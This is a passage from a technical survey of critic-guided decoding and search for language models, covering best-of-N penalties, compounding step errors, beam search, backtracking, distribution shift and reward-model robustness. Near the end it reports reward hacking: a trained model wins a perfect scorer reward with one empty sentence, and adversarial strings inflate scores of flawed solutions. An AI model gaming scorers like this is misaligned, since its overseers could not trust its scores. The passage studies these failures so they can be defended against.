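On BBH-Hard, plain selection (first row) chose a correct answer less than 2% of the time. The penalty prevents most of the loss on GSM8K and part of it elsewhere. On both harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model (last row) worked best, so the penalty replaced the scores more than it corrected them. One of Yu and colleagues' examples suggests that the penalty responds to an answer's format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because it lacked the required format for the final result.

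The method requires no human labels. It needs sampled answers to train the predictor and two extra network passes per candidate, which take about as much compute as the scoring itself. Penalty weights of 0.6 to 0.8 did best on GSM8K, on a scale where 0 means using the reward model alone and 1 means using the penalty alone. A predictor that matched the activations more closely gave slightly worse results, because it also predicted unusual answers well and so failed to flag them. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's activations with those of a random network, accuracy at N = 512 reached only 74.9% at the best weight, compared with 81.0% using the original activations.

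The proof that the penalty improves on best-of-N covers only a simplified linear case with strong assumptions. The penalty counts against unfamiliar answers, whether they are original solutions or bad answers that the reward model overrates. But if the base model often writes a certain kind of bad answer and the reward model scores it highly, the prediction error will be low, so the penalty will do little to stop that answer from being chosen.

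## How errors compound when every step is scored

Best-of-N scores each answer once, after it is finished. Token reweighting uses a critic at every token, and beam search uses one at every step or block, so an error too small to matter in one choice can affect the same answer hundreds of times. How much the errors add up depends on how consistent the estimates for neighbouring prefixes are with each other, and on whether the search can undo a choice.

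### A small error at every token

Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate the effect with the letters a, b and c. The base model generates texts of H letters, and each letter is a, b or c with probability 1/3. A text earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c, and 0 otherwise. The ideal steered model therefore generates only a and b, each half the time. A prefix that contains a c has a value of 0. Any other prefix has a value of (2/3)^(letters still to come), because each remaining letter has a 2/3 chance of not being c.

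Suppose a critic gets all these values right, except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. The steering multiplies each base probability by the critic's estimate, as FUDGE does. The letter c then never appears, and the letter a appears with probability

(1 + ε) / (2 + ε)

instead of 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the share of a is 52.4%. A text of 400 letters contains about 210 of them instead of 200. Since the count in an ideal text varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10, the excess is about one standard deviation, and nobody could spot it in a single text. At 10,000 letters the excess is 238 and the standard deviation only 50. The count is now nearly five standard deviations too high, which would happen about once in a million ideal texts.

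The excess grows in proportion to H, while chance variation grows only with √H. The distance between the steered and ideal distributions therefore grows in proportion to ε√H, until the two barely overlap. The KL divergence from the ideal grows by about 0.001 nats per letter, reaching 0.45 nats at 400 letters and 11.3 at 10,000. Because the letter a is harmless, every steered text still receives the full reward, and only the mix of texts is wrong. But the same arithmetic applies to any feature, including a harmful one, that a critic slightly overrates wherever it appears.

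If the same critic scored only finished texts, the error would not grow. Reweighting whole texts by their final scores would raise the share that end in a to 52.4%, whatever their length, and would not affect the earlier letters.

In a second example, the critic's values are correct but one token late. The base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. At the steering strength that Rohatgi and colleagues chose, the ideal steered model writes a 1 about 73% of the time. The critic gives each prefix the true value of the prefix one token shorter, which is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9. Both candidates for the next token get the same score, so the steering does nothing and the text is still half 0s. The critic's score reflects each choice one token later, when token reweighting can no longer change it.

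A critic's feedback could plausibly come late in real text, because half an equation is often harder to judge than a whole one. To test whether training produces a critic with this delay, Rohatgi and colleagues built a task from blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block shows whether the bits before it contained an even number of 1s, and a text succeeds only if every block does. Their critic learned to score the last bit well before it learned to score the earlier bit that decides the outcome.

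### When the errors do not grow

These failures disappear if the critic's estimates are consistent, meaning that the estimate for each prefix equals the average of the estimates for the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the base model's probabilities. True values are always consistent. The three-letter critic's estimates are inconsistent because, if it scores a prefix ending in b at v, its estimates for the three prefixes one token longer average 1.05v.

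A consistent critic can still be wrong, but its estimates are the exact values for a slightly different reward, and token reweighting samples from the ideal distribution for that reward. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the estimates are never off by more than a factor κ, the steered distribution lies within √(2 ln κ) of the intended one at any text length. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. For κ = 1.1, the limit is 0.44. Without consistency, the limit they can prove is H times larger, where H is the number of tokens. For κ = 1.1, that limit is uninformative for texts longer than two tokens, because it exceeds 1, the maximum possible distance.

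Training a critic by regression does not guarantee that its estimates are consistent. One way to guarantee consistency is to train a second language model and compute the estimates from the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. Earlier experiments had found these implicit critics more effective at steering token by token. Rohatgi and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation, but note that implicit critics may be harder to learn. The CD-Q method of Mudgal and colleagues trains its critic towards a similar consistency, but the theorem does not cover it, because CD-Q steers with exp(λ × estimate), which can be inconsistent even when the estimates are consistent.

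### The chance of staying on a path that can succeed

Beam search can fail in a single round by discarding every prefix that could still lead to the correct answer. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) call such prefixes viable and analyse how often a round discards them all. (PRM stands for process reward model.) They model a prefix's score as its true value plus a bounded bias and independent, normally distributed noise.

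They start with a search that keeps a single prefix. It fails at a step if some non-viable candidate outscores all the viable ones. That must happen if the noise on every viable candidate stays below some level, while the noise on at least one non-viable candidate exceeds that level by more than the viable candidates' lead. With m viable and n non-viable candidates, the chance of failure is therefore at least

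Φ(a)^m × [1 − Φ(a + g)^n],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is the chosen level, and g is the largest lead of a viable candidate over a non-viable one. Both a and g are in units of the noise's standard deviation. The bound holds for every a, so one can pick the a that makes it largest.

Suppose a search has 16 candidates, and each viable one leads the non-viable ones by two standard deviations. The search loses every viable candidate at least 7% of the time if two are viable, and at least 20% of the time if only one is. A weak base model therefore increases this risk, because it supplies fewer viable candidates and more non-viable ones that might outscore them by chance. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that a viable one is present, but it also adds non-viable ones.

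A lost path cannot return, so the chances multiply. If the search loses its way with probability at least δ₁ at the first step, δ₂ at the second and so on, then the chance that it is still on a viable path after T steps is at most

(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) ⋯ (1 − δ_T).

If each step loses 1% of searches, 90% survive 10 steps but only 37% survive 100. The decline comes entirely from repetition, because the theorem assumes that the scorer's noise never increases with depth. Scoring less often leaves fewer chances to lose a search. For example, the value-guided search of Wang and colleagues scores once per 4,096 tokens, so it makes only a handful of selections per solution.

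Almost every prefix a language model writes is viable in the literal sense, because the model could always write that the previous steps were wrong and start again. The result therefore applies to models that seldom recover from a bad step. A reasoning model that often corrects itself should lose less than the product suggests.

### What a wider beam changes

A beam that keeps w prefixes loses its last viable one only if at least w non-viable candidates outscore all the viable ones. In the example with two viable candidates among 16, keeping four prefixes instead of one lowers the guaranteed loss from about 7% to about 0.5% per step. If every step were like this, the upper limit on survival over 100 steps would rise from less than 0.1% to about 63%. The limit would still shrink with every additional step.

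The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent. If a critic overrates a mistaken idea, it probably overrates every prefix built on that idea, so all four survivors may contain the same mistake. Beam search makes this more likely because several survivors can share a parent.

A wider beam also cannot fix a search that ranks prefixes by the wrong quantity. A prefix's value is the average reward over what the base model would write next, so it can be low for an opening that guided search could turn into an excellent answer. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which beam search fails even with exact values. In a version with texts of 20 random bits, a text that starts with 1 always earns 1/512, while a text that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten bits are all 0 and nothing otherwise. The opening 0 has a value of 1/1,024, half that of the opening 1, so a beam of up to 512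 prefixes discards every text that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Token reweighting with the same values starts with 0 a third of the time, and the critic then guides the last ten bits to the full reward.

### Guided search against independent answers

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested whether scoring each step helps in practice, using 23 sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its accompanying process reward model.

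| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search with four prefixes | 71.9 |
| Best of six candidates at each step | 71.6 |
| Majority vote over eight answers | 71.4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 |

The beam and Monte Carlo searches generated considerably more tokens than best-of-8, but the differences in their results could be due to chance. Greedy best-first search depends most heavily on comparing unfinished answers, because it always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree and stops at its first finished answer. For 79.8% of problems, at least one of eight independent answers was correct, so the scorer often failed to pick out a correct answer that the model had already written.

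The scores were least reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search therefore permanently discards its first partial solutions when the scores are least reliable. The Monte Carlo search in this study used only the scores of completed solutions, which Cinquin and colleagues think explains why it ranked best among the tree searches. Drawing 20 candidates per step instead of six did not help the one-prefix search, which scored 71.2%.

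This result comes from one model paired with one scorer, but Joo and Klabjan found much the same with two smaller base models and another scorer. Plain beam search did worse than best-of-N in nine of 16 combinations of model, problem set and budget, and better in five.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling and found that beam search had a large early advantage that later reversed. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of them was correct. At each step, the beam search generated eight candidates for every prefix it kept.

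On GSM8K, search with a step-correctness scorer beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, search with a critic that estimated the chance of success fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The next table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, by problem difficulty for one base model, DeepSeekMath 7B.

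| Scorer and number of solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, 1 solution | 11.6 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| Chance of success, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Step correctness, 1 solution | 8.5 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| Step correctness, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

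The deficit was generally larger on harder problems, the ones search is supposed to help with. It was larger still on difficulty levels left out of the training data.

To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang completed each candidate prefix several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the success critic, every step had valid candidates, but the search discarded all of them at some step. In the remaining failures, the base model produced no valid candidate at some step.

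The strict ranking keeps the critic's eight highest-scoring prefixes out of 64. The alternative is to draw eight at random, weighted by exp(score / temperature). At a temperature of 10, the draw is close to uniform, yet it kept at least one valid prefix more often than the strict ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 6.1 on MATH. The scores could still be informative, because the top eight can all share one fault, which is rare in a random eight.

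Counting a problem as solved if any solution is correct favours repeated sampling, because its solutions are more varied. A user who needs one answer must still choose the correct solution, a task in which Cinquin and colleagues found much room for error. But the comparison also favours beam search by ignoring the extra text it generated, so an equal compute budget would have made search look worse.

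These findings are compatible with the success of Wang and colleagues' value-guided search, which made few selections and chose the final answer by weighted vote.

### Random backtracking

If the trouble is that choices are permanent, one remedy is to let the search erase tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues do this with VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised in 1989 for sampling solutions to counting problems. VGB treats all possible prefixes as a tree and moves through it as follows:

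1. Start with the prompt alone.
2. Give the option of erasing the last token a weight equal to the critic's estimate for the current prefix.
3. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its base probability times the critic's estimate for the extended prefix.
4. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights, and repeat.

The version in the proofs also stays in place half the time, runs for a fixed number of moves, and starts over if it ends on an unfinished text.

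In the three-letter example, erasing corrects the error because the critic's overestimate makes the letter a more likely to be erased as well as more likely to be added. Let v be the true value of the current prefix, and suppose the text is far from finished and contains no c. The weight for adding a is 1/3 × 1.1 × 1.5v = 0.55v, and the weight for adding b is 0.5v. If the prefix ends in b, erasing has a weight of v and a probability of 48.8%. If it ends in a, the overestimate raises the weight of erasing to 1.1v and its probability to 51.2%.

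The two effects cancel exactly for finished texts, as long as the walk scores those texts with the true reward instead of the critic's estimate. Given enough moves, the finished texts then follow the ideal distribution, even though the critic's errors never shrink. This requires the critic's estimates for unfinished text to be within some constant factor of the true values, and a larger factor means a longer walk. If only a learned scorer can judge the finished text, the method cannot reach the ideal distribution, but it still prevents the errors from multiplying with length.

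A weaker guarantee needs only estimates that are accurate on average over the text that ideal steering would produce. Accuracy on the base model's ordinary output is not enough. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a critic whose average error on that output is exponentially small but which gives no help on the prefixes that matter for steering.

Backtracking makes generation slower. With accurate values, the walk goes back about as often as it goes forward, so it needs on the order of H² moves to cover H tokens. For 400 tokens, that is roughly 160,000 moves, compared with 400 for token reweighting. Most runs of the basic algorithm end on an unfinished text, so it needs about H³ moves to return a finished one. A known modification reduces this to about H².

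Rohatgi and colleagues tested a faster version of VGB that stops at the first finished text, which can bias the result. With trained critics, VGB followed the ideal distribution more closely than token reweighting in the three-letter task, and its advantage grew with length. On the blocks of bits, where the feedback came late, it found successful texts in less time. When a small transformer had to close unusual sequences of brackets, VGB combined accuracy and variety better than block-wise search.

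The tests with ordinary language models were small. In one, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had to write test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the ideal distribution of test lengths better than token reweighting did, with an error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0) against 92.2 (standard error 6.6). The two methods did about equally well on the variety of the tests and the types of object in them. In another task, the same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent across a broad range of settings. The experiments therefore support the theory for short outputs, but they do not show that the method's compute requirements are practical for long answers.

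Later work extends the idea to models that do not generate output from left to right. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked positions in any order, where backtracking means masking a token again. Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, apply it to continuous data such as images, where the procedure removes noise and adds it back. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, their sampler converges to the intended distribution despite errors in the intermediate scores. Doubling the number of checkpoints only about doubles the average number of updates needed to finish a sample.

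### Keeping prefixes that differ

The remedy of Joo and Klabjan keeps beam search and changes which prefixes survive. Their method, maximin search, assumes that a scorer makes similar errors on similar prefixes. It keeps the set of prefixes with the highest value of

total score − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs),

where the sum counts both orders of each pair and also each prefix paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the process reward model's internal representations. B limits how large the scorer's shared errors can be. Under the smoothness assumption, the penalty equals the largest total error that the scorer could be making on the chosen set, so the rule picks the set with the best worst case.

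Suppose the search can keep two of three prefixes. Two are near-copies that score 0.90 and 0.88, and the third takes a different approach and scores 0.60. Each pair's total is the sum of its scores minus a penalty, which is B times the square root of its summed similarities. The similarities sum to 4 for the two copies and to about 2 for a dissimilar pair, so the penalties are 2B and about 1.41B. At B = 0.2, the search keeps the two copies, which total 1.38 against 1.22 for the best dissimilar pair. At B = 1, it keeps the dissimilar pair, which totals 0.09 against −0.22 for the copies. Ordinary beam search corresponds to B = 0, so it would keep the copies.

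Finding the best set is impractical for large pools, so the algorithm builds a good set greedily, with some randomness, and then swaps members as long as this improves the set. B should come from known scoring errors. When these are unavailable, Joo and Klabjan use the largest change in score within a solution as a rough substitute. The selection adds about 0.3% to the running time.

The tests of the method used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500, the largest of the harder problem sets tested.

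| Base model and budget | Best-of-N | Plain beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 solutions | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, 64 solutions | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi, 16 solutions | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi, 64 solutions | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

The consistency of maximin search's gains is more persuasive than their size. It was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 settings, and its average gain across all 16 was about 2 percentage points over beam search and 1.4 over best-of-N. Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17–35% over plain beam search, but this is an average of relative gains, which low baseline scores inflate. On one set of 30 problems, a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling.

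In a test on 100 problems with moderate random noise added to the scores, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. This is encouraging, but the noise was independent from one prefix to the next, so the test did not cover errors shared across prefixes, which the penalty is meant to guard against.

### Guided solutions that do not compete

In beam search, one overrated prefix can displace every other path. Verifier-guided self-consistency avoids this by building several solutions separately and taking a majority vote at the end. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use two scores for each proposed step: the probability that the step is correct, and the probability that the solution will succeed from there. The base model proposes a step, and the algorithm accepts it with probability

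(step correctness × chance of success)^α.

If the algorithm rejects the step, the base model generates another. After five rejections, the algorithm picks one of the five at random, strongly favoring higher scores. The setting α controls how much the algorithm relies on the scores. For example, if the two scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the acceptance probability is 72% at α = 1 and 19% at α = 5.

Fadeeva and colleagues compared methods on five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the solutions, and 7-billion-parameter models scored them. The scoring models were trained on data from MATH, one of the five sets, but not on the other four.

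| Method | MATH (%) | ScienceQA (%) | Average of five sets (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided answer | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 587 |
| 25 answers, vote weighted by score | 80.5 | 67.0 | 59.4 | 14,791 |
| Beam search on step correctness, top answer | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| Beam search on step correctness, majority vote | 78.4 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 19,911 |
| Beam search on chance of success, majority vote | 79.0 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 12,639 |
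| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 15,179 |

Beam search guided by step correctness used over 30 times as many tokens as a single unguided answer, yet its average accuracy was lower. It improved accuracy on MATH but seriously reduced it on ScienceQA. Part of the problem is that a step that merely restates the question is correct but makes no progress, and Fadeeva and colleagues found that step scores can favour such steps. Beam search guided by the chance of success reached 58.7% accuracy even without a vote.

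How the final answer was chosen mattered nearly as much, as it had for Wang and colleagues. With the same search and scores, voting among the surviving solutions instead of returning the highest-scoring one raised the average from 46.0% to 57.0%.

Verifier-guided self-consistency still beat beam search by 2.3 points when beam search also used both scores and a majority vote, which averaged 60.8%, so its advantage does not come only from having two scores. However, it needed about a third more compute than the best beam search in the table, and its accuracy depends on α. It averaged 59.5% at α = 1, below that beam search, but beat it at α = 5, 10 and 20.

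Fadeeva and colleagues also varied the budget on samples of 100 problems. On MATH, beam search remained competitive as the budget grew. On ScienceQA, beam search guided by step correctness began to deteriorate once it kept three prefixes with three candidates each. On a set of olympiad problems, it began to deteriorate at about five prefixes with five candidates each. Verifier-guided self-consistency stayed among the best methods at nearly every budget.

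## What happens when search leaves the critic's training data

Developers train a critic on text that the base model usually writes, but search leads to prefixes that the base model rarely writes. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Choosing the best of eight candidates can make a given step up to eight times more likely, so after ten such choices a prefix can be up to 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times more likely than under the base model alone. Even the 2.5 million traces used to train the critic in Wang and colleagues' value-guided search might not include a similar prefix.

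Distribution shift can cause two errors. The critic's estimate can be wrong for an unfamiliar prefix because its training data contained few similar ones. Even an estimate that is exactly right for the base model can be wrong for the steered model, which will continue the text differently.

In the earlier nosebleed example, a perfect critic scores "Lean" at 0.36, but steering at λ = 5 raises the average reward after it to 0.72. If a rival opening always led to a reward of 0.5, a search would drop "Lean" and get the worse result. More samples from the base model can help a critic judge rare prefixes, but they won't raise this score to 0.72. The critic can also score an opening too high, if flawed steering leads to worse endings than the base model would have written.

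### Atari agents that played worse with search

*Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) documented the damage from unfamiliar states in Atari games. The study used publicly available agents that had learned to play from 50 million frames. Each agent has a critic that estimates the future score after every possible action, and the agent plays the action with the highest estimate. Hallak and colleagues added a tree search that tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth. The search scored each sequence by adding the points won along the way to the critic's estimate at the end, then played the first action of the best sequence. It ran on an exact simulator of the game, so its predictions of what each action would do were always correct.

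Looking ahead lowered the agent's score in many games instead of raising it, sometimes to the level of random play, and searching just one step ahead did the most harm. In one frame of Breakout, the ball was falling and the agent needed to move left. It did so without search, but with search the critic scored the position after moving left lowest, and the agent moved right. The agent had nearly always moved left at such moments during training, so the critic had learned, correctly, that the game was almost lost in those positions. It had hardly seen the alternatives and overrated them. Across whole games, the agent with one-step search chose the same action as the agent without search in only 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite.

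Hallak and colleagues trace the failure to the winner's curse, which is worse for unfamiliar branches because the critic's errors there are larger. Frostbite has 18 actions, so a search two steps deep compares 324 end points. Of these, 18 follow the agent's usual first action and 306 follow a different one. Suppose all are equally good, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the 18 and 2 for the 306. The highest estimate is then too high by about 1.8 on average among the 18 and about 5.8 among the 306, so the search will usually abandon the agent's usual action for one that is no better.

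Their correction subtracts this difference, about 4 here, from the unusual branches. They estimate the size of the errors with the Bellman error, which is how much the critic's estimate for an action changes after looking one step ahead. In Frostbite, the Bellman error was twice as large for other actions as for the agent's own choices.

The corrected search beat plain search at every depth in every game tested except Asteroids, where plain search did equally well. At depth four it often more than doubled the original agent's score, and in BeamRider it raised the score about fivefold. Some of this gain comes from tuning, because Hallak and colleagues multiplied the correction by a constant and tried several values. Agents that also searched during training did not need the correction, since their critics learned from the states that search visits.

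### Measuring a critic's uncertainty

Critics for text show the same weakness. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, scored each reasoning step several times while randomly switching off parts of the scorer's network. If the scores vary a lot, the step is probably unlike the training data. On 50 mathematics questions, the scores of two process reward models varied much more when the solutions came from a base model unlike those that produced their training data. In one beam search, a step with a calculation error scored higher (0.85) than a correct step (0.76). The standard deviation was 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one, so the variation pointed to an error that the score alone did not reveal.

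Song and colleagues use this signal to decide which promising but uncertain candidates to score again. With equal compute, their search was consistently more accurate than best-of-N and beam search on MATH-500. They also prove that the accuracy loss in plain search grows in proportion to the number of steps, but grows only with roughly the square root of that number when the search averages more and more scores per candidate. The proof assumes that the scores are right on average, so it does not cover the more worrying case of a scorer that consistently overrates one kind of mistake.

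Yu, Li and Wang (2025) followed up their study of beam search with *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, in which they gave a critic ten slightly different outputs and measured how much those outputs disagreed. To fill each place in the beam, their search draws a random combination of the ten outputs and keeps the prefix with the highest score under that combination. A prefix with a low average score can therefore survive if the outputs disagree about it. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems for which at least one solution was correct.

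| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary guided search | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

Allowing for uncertainty removed most of the damage when the search produced 16 solutions, but it lowered the score by almost 8 points when the search produced only one. Yu and colleagues add that it helps little on the harder MATH problems, where the critic is too weak, and that a critic can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

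The Atari correction lowers the scores of unfamiliar branches, while this method gives them an extra chance. Each suits its setting, because the Atari agent's usual action was already good, whereas the critic may underrate the correct path through a mathematics problem. Lowering the scores of unfamiliar branches is safer when accepting a bad answer does more harm than missing a good one.

### Retraining the critic on steered text

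A more direct remedy is to train the critic on the text that steering produces. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, call their version iterative value refinement. It works as follows:

1. The base model writes four answers to each training prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The critic learns to predict these scores from the answers' prefixes, as in earlier methods.
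3. The critic steers the base model, which writes four new answers to each prompt.
4. The reward model scores the new answers, and the critic trains on their prefixes. Steps 3 and 4 can then repeat.

Retraining the critic on the steered model's answers addresses both errors. These answers contain prefixes that the base model seldom writes by itself, so the critic becomes more familiar with them. Their labels also come from endings that the steered model wrote, so the critic learns what happens under steering. However, the labels always lag one round behind, because the retrained critic steers differently from the one used to generate the answers. Liu and colleagues treat the mismatch as a single gap, and their experiments do not separate the two effects.

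The method was tested on dialogues from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a critic of about 1 billion parameters. With block-wise beam search, the average reward was 2.8 after one round of training, 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. On a summarisation task, the second round added only 0.05. When summaries were steered by reweighting probabilities instead, the rewards of FUDGE, ARGS and another value-guided method began to fall once the KL divergence per token passed 0.4. At 0.8, the retrained critic still achieved a reward of about 3.5, while the others were below 3.2. This is consistent with retraining extending the range in which a critic is reliable.

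These rewards come from the same reward model that labelled the training data. GPT-4, used as an outside check, preferred the refined method's dialogues to the base model's in 77.5% of comparisons, against 64.9% for FUDGE. But refinement also used eight times as much training compute as FUDGE, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of steered data. The procedure also never updates the reward model. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, steering will produce more of them, and each round will train the critic to steer toward them.

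Liu and colleagues also tested refined critics against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained one critic on answers from a standard Llama 3 model and another on answers from an "uncensored" variant. A safety classifier judged the responses to 200 test prompts.

| Model | Safe without steering (%) | Critic from standard model (%) | Critic from uncensored model (%) |
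|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama 3 | 92.9 | 96.1 | 97.5 |
| Uncensored variant | 65.3 | 81.0 | 86.2 |

The critic trained on the uncensored model's answers did better with both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that those answers were more varied, which would fit the idea that a critic must be trained on bad text to detect it. But the difference on the standard model was about three prompts, and the training prompts came from the same collection of attacks as the test prompts.

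### Scorers under deliberate pressure

Search leaves the critic's training data as a side effect of seeking high scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) deliberately pushed scorers away from their training data. They tested two sizes of Skywork's process reward model, which estimates the chance of success, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, which looks for the first wrong step.

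The first test used edited versions of existing solutions or of the questions attached to them. A good scorer should give the same score when only the wording changes and a much lower score when the edit makes the reasoning wrong. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
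| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in style barely affected either scorer's results. False assumptions and altered numbers changed Qwen's scores substantially but often had little effect on Skywork's. The result for unrelated questions is unclear because the paper's text says Skywork detects the mismatch better than Qwen, which contradicts these averages.

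Tiwari and colleagues then used the scorers' gradients to search for short strings that raise the score of flawed solutions. With the small Skywork model, the best string raised the average score of eight held-out solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.39. Qwen's rose from 0.29 to 0.31 at best, and longer strings lowered it. Eight solutions is a small sample, and ordinary search would almost never generate such strings, so the test matters mainly if an attacker can insert text into the scorer's input.

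Reinforcement learning produced failures in natural text. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, using a scorer's output as the only reward. With the small Skywork scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no wrong step, so the high score was correct by Qwen's standard. The test was harsh because a model this small solves hardly any of these problems, so training had little correct reasoning to reinforce.

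Rephrasing the Skywork-trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The model had scored 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from wording alone. On ordinary solutions, rephrasing had changed the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02. The two tests used different sizes of the Skywork model, but the contrast suggests that a scorer can be insensitive to style on ordinary text and still reward style in text optimised against it.

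### What a collection of failures can certify

Developers can look for such failures, retrain the scorer on them, and search again. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) derives what this process can guarantee. Its search starts from correct solutions and looks for edits that make the answer wrong while raising the score. It sorts the edits by type and size into a grid of 25 cells and, in each cell, keeps the edit that raises the score most.

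Suppose that after retraining, the severity is provably at most ε in a share ρ of the cells, and at most U in the rest. The average of the cells' worst severities is then no more than

ρε + (1 − ρ)U,

and no more than a share 1 − ρ of the cells can exceed ε. Coverage therefore limits the average and the number of bad cells. It does not limit the worst failure, because a single uncovered cell can hold the most severe one.

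Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells, in which the worst severity starts at 1 and repair lowers the severity of each covered cell to 0.017. As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the worst remaining severity stayed at 0.954. At 96% coverage it was still 0.616, although the formula limits the average to about 0.04. At 99.8%, with one cell left uncovered, it was 0.149.

A guarantee about the worst case requires a way to measure how different two failures are. If every possible failure lies within a distance r of a tested one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no failure can exceed ε + L × r. Nobody has established L or r for natural language. When Shihab and Afrin used rough estimates from their real data, the limit was 0.48, higher than the worst failure they had found, 0.294. The limit fell below 0.294 only when they had tested every cell.

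Even the guarantee about averages is hard to obtain in practice, because it requires proof that a covered cell contains nothing worse than ε. A search that finds no further failures does not prove this. The grid also leaves out any type of failure its designers did not think of.

On real data, the search found 44 failures in the Qwen scorer when a solution's score was the average of its step scores. Padding a solution with harmless steps was enough to cause them. For example, if a four-step solution averages 0.7, adding four harmless steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.8, even if the final answer is now wrong. Using the lowest step score instead reduced the failures to one, because padding cannot raise a minimum. On the harder MATH-500 problems, there were still 19 failures with the lowest step score, but the largest raised the score by only 0.02.

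Retraining on the failures reduced the share of new problems with a successful attack from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The worst remaining attack kept more than half of its original severity. Retraining on randomly generated attacks worked at least as well as retraining on the attacks sorted into a grid, so the benefit of the grid is that it records what developers have tested.

### Agents whose exploration has consequences

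A language model that only writes text can discard a bad branch and waste only compute, but an agent that uses tools may already have acted. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives sending an email, making a trade and administering medication as examples of actions that a search cannot undo. Wei and colleagues describe a workaround in which a language model simulates the results of each action and the search runs inside the simulation. But the simulator is also a learned model and, like the critic, can be wrong about unfamiliar situations.

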